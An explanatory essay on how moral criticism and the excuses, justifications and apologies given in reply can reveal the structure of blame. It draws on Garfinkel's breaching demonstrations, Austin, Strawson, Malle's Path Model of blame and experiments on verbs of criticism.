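# Using Moral Criticism and Its Replies to Study How People Think About Right and Wrong

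## Criticism and reply as evidence about moral thought

Moral criticism is any act by which someone expresses disapproval of a person for violating a norm. It ranges from a mild objection to an attack. The person criticized usually answers with a denial, an excuse, a justification or an apology. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists have all studied these exchanges, because the critic has to choose facts that make the conduct a fault, and the person criticized has to choose facts that might make it less of one. If people choose these facts in regular ways, the patterns are evidence about how they represent right and wrong.

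In an invented exchange between two colleagues, Ruth tells Tom, "You read my message out in the meeting." Tom replies, "I thought everyone knew." Ruth says, "You could have asked," and Tom concedes, "You're right, I'm sorry."

Ruth's opening line contains no moral word. Taken literally, it reports an event Tom already knows about, since he caused it. He still hears a complaint, but only because he and Ruth share an unstated norm, roughly that you don't pass on what someone wrote to you without asking. He would naturally have answered "Yes, and?" if he hadn't shared that norm.

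His actual answer is that he mistakenly believed everyone already knew what the message said, so reading it out would expose nobody. He doesn't deny reading it out or claim that it was a good thing to do. He is pleading ignorance, which can help him only if what he believed at the time affects how much he is at fault.

Ruth could call him a liar at this point, but she leaves his belief unchallenged and says, "You could have asked." She is claiming both that he had an easy way to find out and that he ought to have used it. Her criticism would be unfair if she had been on a plane and out of reach all day, and irrelevant if people had no duty to check before reading out each other's messages.

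Tom's last line is an admission because it includes "You're right." The word "sorry" alone would not make it one, since people also say they are sorry about a bereavement they had no part in.

### The terms

A norm is a standard for what people should do that members of a community largely follow and expect of one another. In their chapter *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, Brown University psychologists Voiklis and Malle argue that people who treat an instruction as a norm take into account both that enough others follow it and that enough others demand it. Drinking coffee in the morning is a habit rather than a norm because many people do it but nobody demands it of them.

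Blame has two easily confused senses. It can mean judging that a particular person is at fault for a norm violation, or expressing that judgement. Ruth might judge Tom to be at fault for a week and never say so. In either sense, blaming someone differs from calling something bad or wrong. On Voiklis and Malle's account, people judge mere events as bad and intentional actions as wrong, whereas blame concerns an agent's particular relation to a violation. The violation may have been unintentional, so Ruth can blame Tom even though he meant no harm.

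Expressing blame hurts its target emotionally or socially. For this reason, Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle (2014) say in *A Social-Conceptual Map of Moral Criticism* that blame requires warrant, meaning that the critic must be able to give grounds for it. Much of the value of these exchanges as evidence depends on this requirement, because people who are expected to give grounds tend to do so, and researchers can then examine those grounds.

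An account is an explanation someone offers for conduct that departs from a norm. The two main kinds are excuses and justifications. In an excuse, the speaker admits that something bad happened but denies full responsibility, as Tom does. In a justification, the speaker accepts responsibility but gives reasons why the act was acceptable. Tom would have been justifying himself if he had said, "The client was about to sign on the wrong figures, and your message had the right ones." An apology is a reply in which the speaker admits both the wrong and responsibility for it, and reaffirms the norm.

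### What "structure" means

Researchers sometimes say that criticism and reply can reveal "the structure of moral thought." The phrase is vague, but four questions cover most of what they want to know.

Tom's excuse and Ruth's answer suggest that blame depends on what a person believed and whether they could have prevented the harm. Other everyday replies point to cause ("it wasn't me"), intention ("I didn't mean to") and reasons ("I had to"). Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe's Path Model of Blame arranges facts like these in an ordered set of questions. Other moral judgements may need fewer of them. According to Voiklis and Malle, people decide whether an act is permissible largely by comparing that type of act with their norms, and they give little weight to the agent's mental state. They give it more weight when they judge wrongness, and they use all of this information when they judge blame.

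Voiklis and Malle think that, for many purposes, it is better to place moral norms and conventions on a continuum than to draw a line between them, as many writers do. At one end are moral norms, which belong to a hierarchy with abstract principles and values at the top. At the other are conventions, each of which can stand alone and regulate a single behaviour or solve a single coordination problem. Betraying a confidence looks like a different sort of offence from using the wrong fork, and people's replies to criticism could help show whether it is. If people accept "nobody told me" as an excuse for using the wrong fork but never for betraying a confidence, that favours a line. A continuum looks better if the same replies work across the whole range and differ only in how easily they succeed.

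Voiklis and colleagues expected people to match their criticism closely to the severity of the offence, much as the law has a principle of proportionality. A critic who screams about a borrowed stapler will probably be told "it's only a stapler", meaning that the offence ranks low on a scale both people are supposed to know. Volume alone is a poor measure of how severe the critic thinks the offence is, because it also varies with the critic's mood and with who else is in the room.

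*Who may enforce a norm?* Ruth wrote the message, so nobody would say that the matter was none of her business. Suppose instead that the complaint came from a colleague who had read out three such messages himself the month before. Tom could reply "you're one to talk" without disputing any fact about his own conduct. The reply challenges the colleague's standing to blame, meaning his entitlement to criticise Tom in this case. When such a reply succeeds, people must be considering the critic as well as the offence and the offender.

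### Rating a story and answering a critic

In a typical study of moral judgement, a participant reads a short story alone and rates how wrong the act was, and nobody replies. Voiklis and colleagues observed that the literature had concentrated on judgement, reasoning and emotion, which are all states inside the person judging. They argued that if morality consisted only of these states, it would be hard to explain how it could serve its main function of regulating behaviour.

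The great strength of the story method is that an experimenter can change one fact and leave the rest of the story alone, which isolates a variable more cleanly than any office quarrel can. For example, Voiklis and Malle cite Cushman and Young's finding that people judge harm that someone brings about as a goal to be less permissible, and more often wrong, than harm that comes as a side effect.

The drawback is that the experimenter decides in advance which facts the story contains, so participants can't show which others they would have looked for. They also risk nothing by their answer. Unlike Ruth, who has to defend hers on the spot, they don't have to explain why they chose a 6 instead of a 3.

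Studying exchanges may also help researchers decide what counts as an error in moral judgement. Researchers often give participants information they "should not" use, such as how likeable the victim was, and diagnose bias when some participants use it. Voiklis and Malle ask who gets to decide what people should leave out, since the philosophers, legal theorists and psychologists who might arbitrate often disagree. They propose using the criteria by which members of a community accept, question or reject one another's judgements. By this standard, a critic is biased if he blames more, or less, than his community will accept. They also think that requiring critics to justify their blame improves judgement, because people challenge those who blurt out accusations, which slows the process down.

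This seems right as a way to find out what a community's norms are, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the blame is fair, since a whole community can be unfair. Voiklis and Malle concede part of this. They say that members of a group may insist on careful, accurate blame for one another but not for outsiders whom they dislike or look down on, and that someone who badly needs acceptance may shift his judgement towards the verdict everyone expects. They also say that nobody had yet tested their hypothesis that social pressure keeps moral judgements honest.

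### Breaking rules to find them

Waiting for people to quarrel is slow, and a norm that everyone follows may never come up. In the 1960s the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel avoided this problem by having his students break rules on purpose, in what sociologists now call breaching experiments. He published the work in an article, *Studies in the routine grounds of everyday activities* (1964), and then in the book *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). He wanted to study what he called the "seen but unnoticed" features of ordinary life, the background expectations that people constantly rely on but can say very little about when asked.

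Garfinkel asked students to start an ordinary conversation with a friend or acquaintance and insist that the other person clarify commonplace remarks. Twenty-three students reported twenty-five such conversations. A woman in a car pool mentioned that she had had a flat tyre the day before, and the student asked what she meant by that. She looked stunned for a moment and then turned hostile: "What a crazy question!" Another student's friend asked, "What's the matter with you? Are you sick?" Within seconds, people were enforcing a rule that hardly anyone could have stated beforehand, something like *don't make people explain what they can expect you to understand*.

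In a more elaborate task, Garfinkel asked students to behave like boarders in their own homes for between fifteen minutes and an hour. They were to be polite, use formal address, avoid anything personal and speak only when spoken to. Of forty-nine students, five refused and four tried without success. Two of those four families treated it as a joke throughout, and the parents in another decided that their daughter was being so nice because she wanted something. In the other forty cases, Garfinkel reports, the families were bewildered and often angry. Although the students had been told to be polite, their families called them selfish, inconsiderate and impolite. One mother was furious that her daughter spoke to her only when spoken to, which she took for disrespect.

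Relatives in these homes began by asking what was wrong, and many then suggested an excuse: the student had been studying too hard, was ill, or had fought with a fiancée. They turned harsh after the student failed to confirm any of these. One father followed his son to his bedroom, told him that he looked bad, and suggested a different job that would not keep him studying so late. The son thanked him but said that he felt fine and only wanted a little privacy. His father then raised his voice and told him to move out if he couldn't treat his mother decently. The father seems to have been looking for a fact that would lessen his son's blame, and he blamed him in earnest once the son rejected it. This fits a later finding in *To err is human but to persist is diabolical* (2024) that people are more likely to reproach a breach of the norms of interaction when the offender gives no account of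 it.

Garfinkel did not regard these as experiments in the strict sense. He called them demonstrations, meant to help a sluggish imagination. He was right to be cautious, because he had no comparison group and the students who wrote the reports had also carried out the demonstrations. The reactions also don't single out one norm. Some families laughed along at first and grew angry only when the student wouldn't stop, so they may have objected to the mockery more than to the formality. Harvey (2012), in *Researching the Real World*, a guide to social research methods, likewise distinguishes breaching studies from classic experiments because they don't aim at control or causal explanation. He also warns about the ethics of using people without their knowledge. One student's sister had already said "We're not rats, you know" to make that objection on the family's behalf.

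Still, the demonstrations led Garfinkel's students to norms that a rating study would have trouble finding, because an experimenter can only write a story about a norm he has already thought of.

### What people leave unsaid

The central difficulty with all of this evidence is that people do not always say what they judge. Voiklis and Malle lay out the steps between an event and a criticism. An observer notices something bad and works out whether somebody violated a norm. She infers what that person intended and knew, then judges whether the act was wrong or the person is to blame. She still has to decide whether she has enough warrant to speak. Even if she does, she may hold back because it is not her role or because she fears retaliation, or she may gossip instead of confronting the offender.

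If Tom were Ruth's manager, she might make the same judgement but say "no worries", or nothing. A researcher would find no violation in the transcript of that meeting.

The distortion can also go the other way. Voiklis and Malle point out that people who know what their community expects may show more outrage than they feel. Others then match it, and the collective condemnation becomes stronger than anything its members felt in private.

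Replies are filtered too, because before deciding whether to deny or admit the wrong, the person being criticized has to guess what the critic wants, how much the critic knows and what the critic could do to him. Tom's "you're right, I'm sorry" may express a conviction, but it may also be the easiest way to end the conversation.

Ordinary politeness hides a lot even when neither person has power over the other. In Garfinkel's clarification task, a man waved cheerfully and asked a student how he was. The student asked whether he meant his health, his finances or his peace of mind. The man went red and said he was only trying to be polite, adding, "Frankly, I don't give a damn how you are."

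People's reactions also depend on their relationship with the person they are reacting to. Garfinkel had another group of students talk to someone while assuming that the person had hidden motives for everything they said. Only two of the thirty-five tried it on strangers. The rest chose friends, housemates or relatives because they feared the situation would get out of hand. Many of these friends and relatives complained of the treatment but tried to explain themselves and make peace, and showed open anger only when that failed. One student repeatedly asked a bus driver whether he would really go down her street, and he shouted at her in front of all the passengers. Two strangers are far too few to generalise from, but anyone who judged the strength of the norm by the strength of the reaction would reach different conclusions from the bus driver than from the friends and relatives.

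The filter weakens some conclusions less than others. If Tom was lying and knew that the message was private, his excuse is worthless as a report of what he believed. But he chose it because he expected Ruth to accept that ignorance lowers blame, and a liar has good reason to get that right. So even insincere replies are decent evidence about the standards people expect others to apply. They are much weaker evidence about what any one person privately thinks, and inferring private views from those expected standards requires an additional argument.

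Silence is harder to use as evidence than a lie. If Ruth said nothing, there might be no norm at all, or she might have forgiven Tom, thought the matter too small to raise, or been afraid of him. How much an observer should learn from her silence depends on how likely she was to speak up if she did mind. Mathematical models of norm learning have to estimate or assume that probability.

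## What excuses and justifications reveal about blame

When Ruth complained, Tom could have answered that it was raining, but that would not have made her blame him less. If a researcher collected all the pleas people make when criticized and noted which ones others accept, she would have something close to a list of the facts on which blame depends. Two Oxford philosophers used imagined cases to work on versions of this idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and psychologists have since built a model of blame around it.

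### Tea-trays, donkeys and trodden hands

J. L. Austin's essay *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) begins by distinguishing between justifying an act and excusing it. Someone who drops a tea-tray is justifying himself if he says that an emotional storm was about to break out, but making an excuse if he says that there was a wasp. Austin says the word "blame" covers two corresponding complaints. Someone who blames you for breaking a vase may mainly disapprove of the breaking, which calls for a justification, or he may take it for granted that the breaking was bad and hold you responsible for it, which calls for an excuse.

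Austin thought that excuses could show how action works. To act, an agent takes in information, sizes up the situation, makes a plan and controls his movements while he carries it out. Nobody notices these parts when an act goes smoothly, but different excuses point to breakdowns in different parts. In Austin's example, your donkey and your neighbour's graze in the same field, and you decide to shoot yours. You shoot the donkey you aimed at, then find that it was your neighbour's. Or you aim at the right donkey, but the animals move as you fire and your neighbour's drops dead. Austin asks whether you should tell your neighbour that it was a mistake or an accident, and leaves the answer to the reader. Most readers will probably call the first case a mistake and the second an accident. Anyone who hears that difference already distinguishes failing to recognise the target from failing to hit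 it, even if he has never thought about it.

Austin thought ordinary vocabulary was worth studying because it contains distinctions that many generations have found useful, and because excuses matter enough in daily life to keep that vocabulary precise. He granted that superstition and error also get into the language, so he treated ordinary usage as a starting point and expected others to improve on it. He also knew that people who are flustered and anxious to escape blame will say almost anything, even calling the same act both a "mistake" and an "accident". He therefore relied on what people agree on after hearing the story in detail, rather than what they blurt out when excusing themselves.

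For some pleas, it stays unclear even after reflection whether they are excuses or justifications. A man who hit someone and pleads provocation might mean that the other person roused such passion in him that he wasn't really acting of his own accord, which would be an excuse. He might instead mean that he had been wronged and was entitled to hit back, which would be a justification. Austin thought people who plead provocation are often unsure which they mean.

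Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) explains why such pleas work. The lecture is mostly about whether blame makes sense if determinism is true (roughly, if earlier causes fix everything people do), but its argument starts with an everyday example. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt or malice, but I won't resent it in the same way. So resentment is largely a response to the attitude behind an injury. People demand a degree of goodwill or regard from one another, and pleas like "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "It was the only way" show that the person who caused the injury still met that demand.

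Other pleas are about the person. Someone who says "He's only a child" or "He wasn't himself" is asking the injured party to stop making the usual demands of him, temporarily or permanently. According to Strawson, "He didn't mean to" removes resentment of this injury without suspending those demands. The offender remains a fully responsible person, and others may resent him for the next thing he does.

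Neither philosopher collected any data. If their sense of what people would say or feel was peculiar to mid-century Oxford, readers could not tell from either work.

### The Path Model, one question at a time

The sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman classified excuses and justifications in a 1968 article, *Accounts*, and other researchers made their own lists. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) reviewed this literature in *A Theory of Blame* and complained that some classifications, including Scott and Lyman's, had more than twenty types, and that nobody had fitted them into one model. They began instead with the judgement of blame. If that judgement depends on a few questions, each defence is an attempt to change the answer to one of them.

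One example is a man, here called Frank, who hits the car next to his in traffic. To blame him, Nora, the woman in the other car, first has to notice that something has happened that violates a norm, in this case a dented door. Then she has to identify an agent who caused it. If a branch fell on her car, she may be upset, but she has nobody to blame. The agent also has to be able to understand norms and adjust his behaviour to them, which rules out babies and people with certain illnesses. Even a modest share in causing the damage is enough to make Nora wonder whether Frank did it on purpose.

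According to Malle and colleagues, what Nora considers next depends on whether she thinks Frank hit her on purpose. If she does, she considers his reasons and blames him more or less depending on how well they justify what he did. If she thinks it was unintentional, he had no reasons for her to consider, so she asks instead whether he had an obligation to prevent the collision and whether he was able to, meaning that he could have both foreseen it and physically avoided it. She will blame him only if she believes or assumes that he had both the obligation and the ability.

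This order comes from how the concepts depend on one another, because it makes sense to ask for Frank's reasons only if one assumes that he acted intentionally. People don't have to work through the steps one at a time. Anyone who hears that a man "forgot his wife's birthday" knows at once that he didn't do it on purpose and that he was supposed to remember. In experiments where people do lack information, the order in which they ask for it broadly matches the prediction.

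Malle and colleagues tie blame to whether a person could have prevented the outcome, whereas an earlier theory by the psychologist Bernard Weiner tied it to whether the person controlled the cause. In their example, Jesse mentions at a party that his eighty-year-old father is in perfect health. Gina, whose father has just died at the same age, becomes very sad. Jesse controlled what he said, and it caused her sadness, but few people would blame him, because he didn't know about her father and couldn't have prevented her reaction.

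They also drop the word "responsibility", which they call hopelessly equivocal because researchers have used it for causation, intention, obligation and blame itself. This changes the definitions slightly. A justification is now a socially acceptable reason for an intentional act, and an excuse cites a cause of an unintentional event that the agent could not prevent. They classify the tea-tray example as Austin did. But someone who commits a crime because of a threat to his life now counts as justified, since he acted intentionally and for a reason that others accept, whereas Austin left open whether a person with no choice has an excuse or a justification. Provocation is still hard to classify. A man who hits back in a rage acts intentionally, so he can appeal to his reasons, but it is unclear where on the path his claim that the rage overwhelmed him belongs.

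The model's biggest gap is that it makes no quantitative predictions, so nobody can use it to work out how much blame a good reason removes. The paper presenting the model acknowledges this and says the same is true of all rival models. It considers simply multiplying the values of the factors, but rejects this because it leaves out the order in which people consider them. Outside the laboratory, people also express degrees of blame through words, facial expressions and actions, which are hard to turn into numbers.

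Because the model has no numbers, it can fit many different results. In one study by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, Jenny tries to burn her lab partner's hand and fails, and the partner then burns herself on a different piece of metal. Participants blamed Jenny less than they did when nobody got hurt. Malle and colleagues suggest that people averaged their blame for Jenny's attempt with zero blame for an injury she didn't cause. That may be right, but the model gave no reason to expect averaging before the result was known.

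### Defending a dented door

The table applies the model to Frank's accident. The scheme and four of the lines (about intention, the girl, the blind spot and the ice) come from Malle and colleagues, and the other lines are invented.

| Nora's question | What Frank can say | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Did something happen that broke a norm? | "That dent was there already." | Yesterday's photograph shows a clean door. |
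| Did Frank cause it? | "The lorry behind pushed me into you." | There is no mark on the back of his car. |
| Is he a person whom others can hold to the norm? | "He has dementia" (his daughter says this for him). | Nora may accept it and ask who gave him the keys. |
| Did he do it on purpose? | "I didn't mean to." | Nora may accept it and ask whether he looked. |
| If so, were his reasons good enough? | "I was trying not to hit the little girl in the crosswalk." | He had plenty of room to brake. |
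| If not, was it up to him to prevent it? | "You were supposed to give way." | He was the one changing lanes. |
| If not, could he have seen it coming? | "You were right in my blind spot." | He could have turned his head. |
| If not, could he physically have avoided it? | "There was ice all over the road." | He could have driven more slowly. |

If Nora believes Frank has dementia, that clears him completely, but he also loses his standing as someone others can deal with on equal terms. Strawson put pleas of this kind in a separate group because they concern the person and not the injury. The plea may also shift the blame to someone else. Malle and colleagues point out that when a dog bites a child, people blame the owner, who could and should have put it on a lead. Nora might reason the same way about Frank's daughter and the keys.

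Frank would usually be unwise to claim that preventing the collision was none of his business, since every driver has a duty not to hit other cars. Malle and colleagues think this defence works best for people whose role exempts them, such as a programmer who says he isn't responsible for his company's food safety. They also say there is little direct evidence about obligation, because most experimenters write stories in which the offender plainly has a duty to prevent the harm.

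The more serious the harm, the better the reason needed to justify it. Avoiding a child in the road easily justifies denting a door, while avoiding a pigeon might not. If Frank had killed Nora, people might disagree about whether even avoiding a child justified it.

### Why "I didn't mean to" isn't enough

If Frank drives into Nora and says "I didn't mean to," she can believe him and still blame him. Nobody would care whether he had checked his mirror if he had rammed her on purpose, but once everyone agrees that it was an accident, the mirror becomes the main issue. By denying intention, he shifts the argument from his reasons to what he should and could have done. This usually helps him, since people blame intentional violations more severely than unintentional ones, but he still has to account for how he drove.

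Ruth's "You could have asked" shifted Tom's case to the question of prevention in the same way. Malle and colleagues observe that pleading ignorance is common but often not enough, because the critic can reply "You should have known that" unless the offender made some effort to find out. Austin had made the related point that excuses rarely clear anyone completely. If you break someone's dish, he says, your best excuse may be clumsiness, which is also a fault.

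This is a small problem for Strawson, because Nora will resent a careless driver even if he bears her no ill will. Strawson can probably answer that people demand regard as well as goodwill, and that a driver who doesn't look shows too little regard. On that reading, Nora asks about the mirror to find out how much regard Frank had for the people around him.

### Having to give grounds

According to Malle and colleagues, a person may say "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but others will not accept "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why." In their account, someone who calls an act wrong need only declare that it violates a norm, while someone who blames a person must support the blame with facts about what that person did, knew, and could have done instead.

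In a well-known finding called "moral dumbfounding", people insist that an act is wrong but can't say why. If blame worked like that, the grounds people give for it would tell us little. Malle and colleagues answer that all the dumbfounding results concern wrongness, not blame. They cite a study in which participants thinking aloud had no trouble explaining why one of two people deserved more blame than the other. The contrast seems real, though perhaps less sharp than they suggest, since people told that something they did is "just wrong" often ask why. Giving reasons fluently is also weak evidence that those reasons produced the judgement.

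They also argue that the public demand for grounds changes how people judge in private. A critic who expects to have to justify her accusation must collect the relevant facts and remember them, and other people can check what she says. In time she should come to apply the same standards to judgments she keeps to herself. Voiklis and Malle conceded that groups may relax the demand when the offender is an outsider. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later article on the Path Model, adds that people also get away with weaker evidence when the offender has low status, when the critic is anonymous or has high status, and when the two are interacting online. The article still presents the central claim as a hypothesis. In 2014 Malle and colleagues had already acknowledged that their analysis of blame as a social process "went far beyond current evidence".

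Philosophers disagree about how closely private blame depends on its public expression. Michael McKenna treats blame as fundamentally a move in a conversation, as when Leslie tells a prejudiced joke, Daphne objects, and Leslie explains or apologises. He thinks unspoken blame derives from this kind of exchange. Brink and Nelkin, in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, argue that private blame is just as basic. People blame the dead, strangers from a distance, and friends silently. Brink and Nelkin suggest that a child or a newcomer to a group could blame someone without understanding the local rules for expressing it. On their view, blame is at its core an aversive attitude towards a person, based on the belief that he is blameworthy, and telling him so is one of several things that may follow.

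Brink and Nelkin's claim is about what blame is, so it doesn't refute a psychological claim about what shapes blame. A habit of giving reasons could still regulate a capacity for blame that people had before they acquired the habit. But their examples show that there is a lot of blame that nobody will ever ask the blamer to defend, and we would need evidence that the pressure of public argument shapes that blame too.

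### Reasons that persuade and reasons that decide

This inference can go wrong if people choose their criticisms and excuses because bystanders will accept them. Suppose Nora is furious because her car is new and Frank was rude when he got out of his. She tells him "You didn't even look" because she knows that bystanders will accept this as a ground for blame and won't accept "I don't like you." Frank mentions the blind spot because he knows they will accept it as an excuse. Their quarrel fits the Path Model perfectly, but the model is wrong about what went on in Nora's head.

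Malle and colleagues reply that expressed blame can't stray from private blame too far or too often, because people contest it using the same information that normally guides private judgement. The reply is circular as an answer to this worry, because it assumes that private judgement normally relies on that information. In their own discussion of scapegoats, they note that Nazi propagandists who blamed Jews for Germany's economic crisis made specific false claims about what Jews had caused and intended. Malle and colleagues take this to show that even propaganda follows the structure of blame. The example does show what the propagandists thought an audience would need to hear, but it also shows that people can choose a target first and supply the causes and intentions afterwards.

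The wording of moral criticism can also mislead researchers. In a scenario by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, the head of a company adopts a profitable programme knowing, but not caring, that it will harm the environment. When participants have to say whether he harmed the environment intentionally, about 80% say yes. When participants in another version could choose the most accurate description, only 1% chose "intentionally" and 86% chose "knowingly". Malle and colleagues conclude that people's concept of intention had stayed the same and that the forced question had led them to comment on his fault. If so, a critic who says "You did that on purpose" may sometimes mean "You knew, and you didn't care", and a researcher who codes the remark as a claim about intention will misread it.

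### A wish to blame

The psychologist Mark Alicke developed the verdict-first possibility into a theory called the culpable control model. As Malle and colleagues describe it, a person who learns of some harm immediately reacts to everything about it, including how bad the outcome was and what sort of person the offender is. A negative reaction creates a desire to blame the offender. This desire distorts the person's judgment of how far the offender controlled his behaviour, how far the behaviour caused the harm, and how far he foresaw the harm or should have.

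In one of Alicke's best-known studies, participants judged a speeding driver to be more of a cause of a car crash if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. If Nora found cocaine in Frank's car, she might sincerely come to think that he was more at fault for the collision. She would be telling the truth about her judgement when she complained about the mirror, and neither she nor anyone listening could tell that finding the cocaine had led her to it.

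Malle and colleagues reply that a man with cocaine to hide may well drive faster and pay less attention, so his motive could be evidence about how he drove. Nobody asked the participants whether they had drawn this conclusion, so both explanations remain possible. Malle and colleagues also object to the word "distort", because it presupposes an agreed standard of correct blame and there isn't one.

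They also argue that the effects often run in the wrong direction for Alicke's theory. In one study by other researchers, participants were told that oxygen tanks in Sam Norton's shed had exploded and killed a teenager. They blamed Norton more if he kept the oxygen to give illegally to football players than if he kept it for a medical delivery business, and less if he kept it for his sick daughter. A desire to blame shouldn't make anyone more lenient. This counts against the theory as Alicke words it, but he could easily fix it by adding that people who like an offender want to let him off.

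A fair test would need a fact that makes people dislike the offender but tells them nothing about what he did. Alicke and a colleague tried this by describing unpleasant behaviour from earlier in the offender's day, and participants blamed the unpleasant man more for accidentally hitting a cyclist with his car or punching a woman. Malle and colleagues reply that in the punching story he had also been rude, pushy and drinking beer, which might bear on whether his later error was an honest one. They concede that a fair test is almost impossible with short written stories, because participants will look for clues in any detail. But if every effect of character can pass as a reasonable inference, the Path Model is also nearly impossible to refute on this point.

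Malle and colleagues propose a way to tell whether people's judgements come from a wish to blame or from ordinary inference. A wish to blame should push every judgement in the same direction, so that a nasty man seems to have caused more, intended more and had worse reasons. If people are drawing inferences, each fact should affect only the judgements it bears on. Learning that a man is strong might change what they think he caused, and learning that he is caring might change what they think his motives were. In two sets of studies by the legal scholar Janice Nadler, one of them with a co-author, information about character changed what participants inferred about the offender's mind but not what they thought he had caused, as Malle and colleagues would expect. Alicke's study supports the wish to blame instead, because the cocaine changed how much of the crash people thought the driver had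 caused.

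## Experiments on how acts of criticism are judged

The Path Model covers how Nora comes to blame Frank, but not what she then decides to do about it. She could scream at him, tell him coldly that he should have looked, or drive home and call him an idiot to her sister. Her judgement might be the same in each case, but most people would approve of some of these responses more than others. A few psychologists have studied this by asking people to judge the critic instead of the offender.

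### Verbs of criticism

English has many verbs for what Nora might do. The linguist Charles Fillmore analysed what some of them imply in his essay "Verbs of Judging" (1971). Someone who *accuses* a colleague takes for granted that the act was bad and claims that the colleague did it, whereas someone who *criticises* a colleague takes for granted that the colleague did it and claims that it was bad.

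Voiklis and colleagues used such implications to map the different acts of criticism. They collected forty synonyms of "blame" from Roget's Thesaurus and dropped any that were rare or had too many unrelated meanings. That left 28, from "chide" and "object to" up to "castigate" and "let someone have it". They put each verb into the sentence "He [verbed] her for the bad thing she had done" and wrote ten questions about it.

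Four questions were about whether the act was more like a private thought or a public action, whether he addressed her or other people, whether the two of them would talk about it afterwards, and whether she would behave better in future. Another four were about how bad her offence was, how intense his emotion was, how thoughtful or impulsive he was, and how socially acceptable his criticism was. The remaining two were about how close the sentence came in meaning to "He blamed her" and "He punished her".

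The team recruited 300 fluent English speakers online and divided them into ten groups of thirty. Each group answered one of the questions for all 28 verbs, using a seven-point scale.

The researchers wanted to know which features go together, so it matters that a separate group rated each one. If the same people had rated both the critic's emotion and the other person's offence, someone who marked "berated" as very emotional might also have marked the offence as very bad, because the two seem to belong together or because they tend to give high ratings. The ratings would then correlate for reasons that had little to do with the verbs. With separate groups, a correlation means that people who thought only about emotion and people who thought only about the offence put the verbs in a similar order.

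Within each group, people mostly agreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as raters become more consistent. It ranged from 0.71 for whether she would reform to 0.97 for whether his criticism was acceptable. But alpha rises with the number of raters, so thirty people who agree only slightly can still produce a fairly high alpha. On average, one rater's answers about reform correlated at just 0.21 with the group's, compared with 0.79 for acceptability. English speakers therefore seem to share a clear idea of which criticisms are acceptable but only a vague idea of which ones would lead someone to reform. Voiklis and colleagues suspect that nobody could judge reform well without knowing more about the offender or the offence.

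They then ran a principal components analysis on the ten sets of ratings. This method combines ratings that rise and fall together across the verbs into a single score, called a component. It picks the components so that a few of them preserve as much of the variation in the original ratings as possible.

Three components accounted for 78% of the variation, but the third was little more than the reform question. The strongest was intensity. High-intensity verbs implied a strong emotion and a severe offence, and raters found them close to punishing. Low-intensity verbs implied acceptable criticism that left room for a conversation. The second component was whether the critic confronted the offender or kept the criticism from her, by telling other people or only thinking it. Raters found criticism to her face more impulsive.

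When the researchers plotted the verbs on these two axes, four clusters kept appearing. The table shows examples from each, starting with the marker verb, the one most typical of its cluster.

| | Directed at the offender | Kept from her |
|---|---|---|
| Intense | lash out at, attack, berate | vilify, revile, slander |
| Mild | point the finger at, accuse, criticise, blame | disapprove of, find fault with, object to |

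"Blame" is in the mild row. Across all the verbs, those closest in meaning to "blame" tended to be mild, and those closest to "punish" tended to be intense. The tendency was modest for "blame", but it gives some reason not to treat blaming as a weaker form of punishing, which writers on the subject often do.

### What the map leaves out

The verbs were less clearly grouped than the table makes them look. Many sat near the centre of the plot and formed a residual cluster with no clear character. Voiklis and colleagues think that context, roles and relationships, which they left out of the study, might separate these verbs. English speakers seem to use "reprimand" mainly when a superior criticises a subordinate and "scold" mainly when an adult criticises a child, and none of the ten questions would detect these differences.

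The map also puts "accuse" and "criticise" in the same cluster, although Fillmore's contrast between them is very important for blame. If Nora accuses Frank of denting her door, he can answer that he didn't do it. If she criticises him for denting it, she takes for granted that he did, and he needs an excuse or a justification. The analysis couldn't show this contrast because the researchers didn't ask what the critic takes for granted.

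Every sentence describes a man criticising a woman. Participants may have found "He lashed out at her" less acceptable than they would have found "She lashed out at him", but the results can't show whether they did. The study also covers only English, and other languages might divide up criticism differently.

A deeper limit is that these verbs describe criticism after the event. Hardly anyone criticises by saying "I berate you." If Ruth complains to Tom about the message, Tom may tell a friend that she lashed out at him, while Ruth says that she objected. Both are describing the same few words, but each chooses a verb that also expresses a judgement of the critic. The study is good evidence that English speakers share a scheme for describing criticism. It does not show whether critics use that scheme when they decide what to say, or whether the severity of an offence predicts how people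 reproach each other in real conversations.

There is some evidence that whether people speak up depends on things unrelated to the offence. A poster, *Seething but Quiet* (2016), describes experiments on power and the expression of blame. In one, participants who felt powerful expressed more blame publicly, while those who felt powerless expressed no less than a control group. This may mean that people normally hold back about as much as the powerless do, and that power removes the restraint.

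### Too harsh and too lenient

On the intensity axis, the verbs that implied the worst offences also implied the least acceptable criticism. This is odd if raters assumed that the critic matched his criticism to the offence, as Voiklis and colleagues expected people to do. An intense verb would then have implied a bad offence and a fitting response, which could have been acceptable. Perhaps people think it is wrong to berate anyone, whatever they did. Or perhaps "berated" suggests that the critic went further than the woman's offence deserved, even if it was a bad one. Participants were told only to assume that she had done something bad, so the study can't separate these explanations.

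To separate the effects of the offence and the criticism, researchers have to vary them independently. Kim, Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle did this in a study presented as a 2015 conference poster. Participants read about offences that ranged from mild to severe and judged how appropriate various levels of criticism would be for each. According to Voiklis and Malle, participants showed a norm against "overblaming" (criticising a mild offence too intensely) and were more tolerant of "underblaming". Voiklis and Malle's summary gives no sample or effect size, so it is hard to say how big the difference was.

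It makes sense that people would tolerate lenient critics more than harsh ones. Overblaming visibly hurts someone more than she deserves, but a critic who underblames may be patient, may know something about the offender's circumstances, or may plan to talk to her later, and an observer usually can't rule these out.

People also seem to vary in how much harshness they accept. In *Moral Social Media*, Kim, Korman and Malle (2016) asked participants about microaggressions, which are unintentional or thoughtless acts that convey a negative message to members of minority groups. A friend of the offender responded with one of four levels of criticism: disapproving, chastising, chewing out or lashing out. Participants who used Facebook more accepted harsher criticism (r = 0.47). The researchers had predicted this because strong blame is relatively acceptable on social media. Heavy users may have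 learned the norm there, but the correlation doesn't establish this, because people who like harsh criticism may also be drawn to places where it is common.

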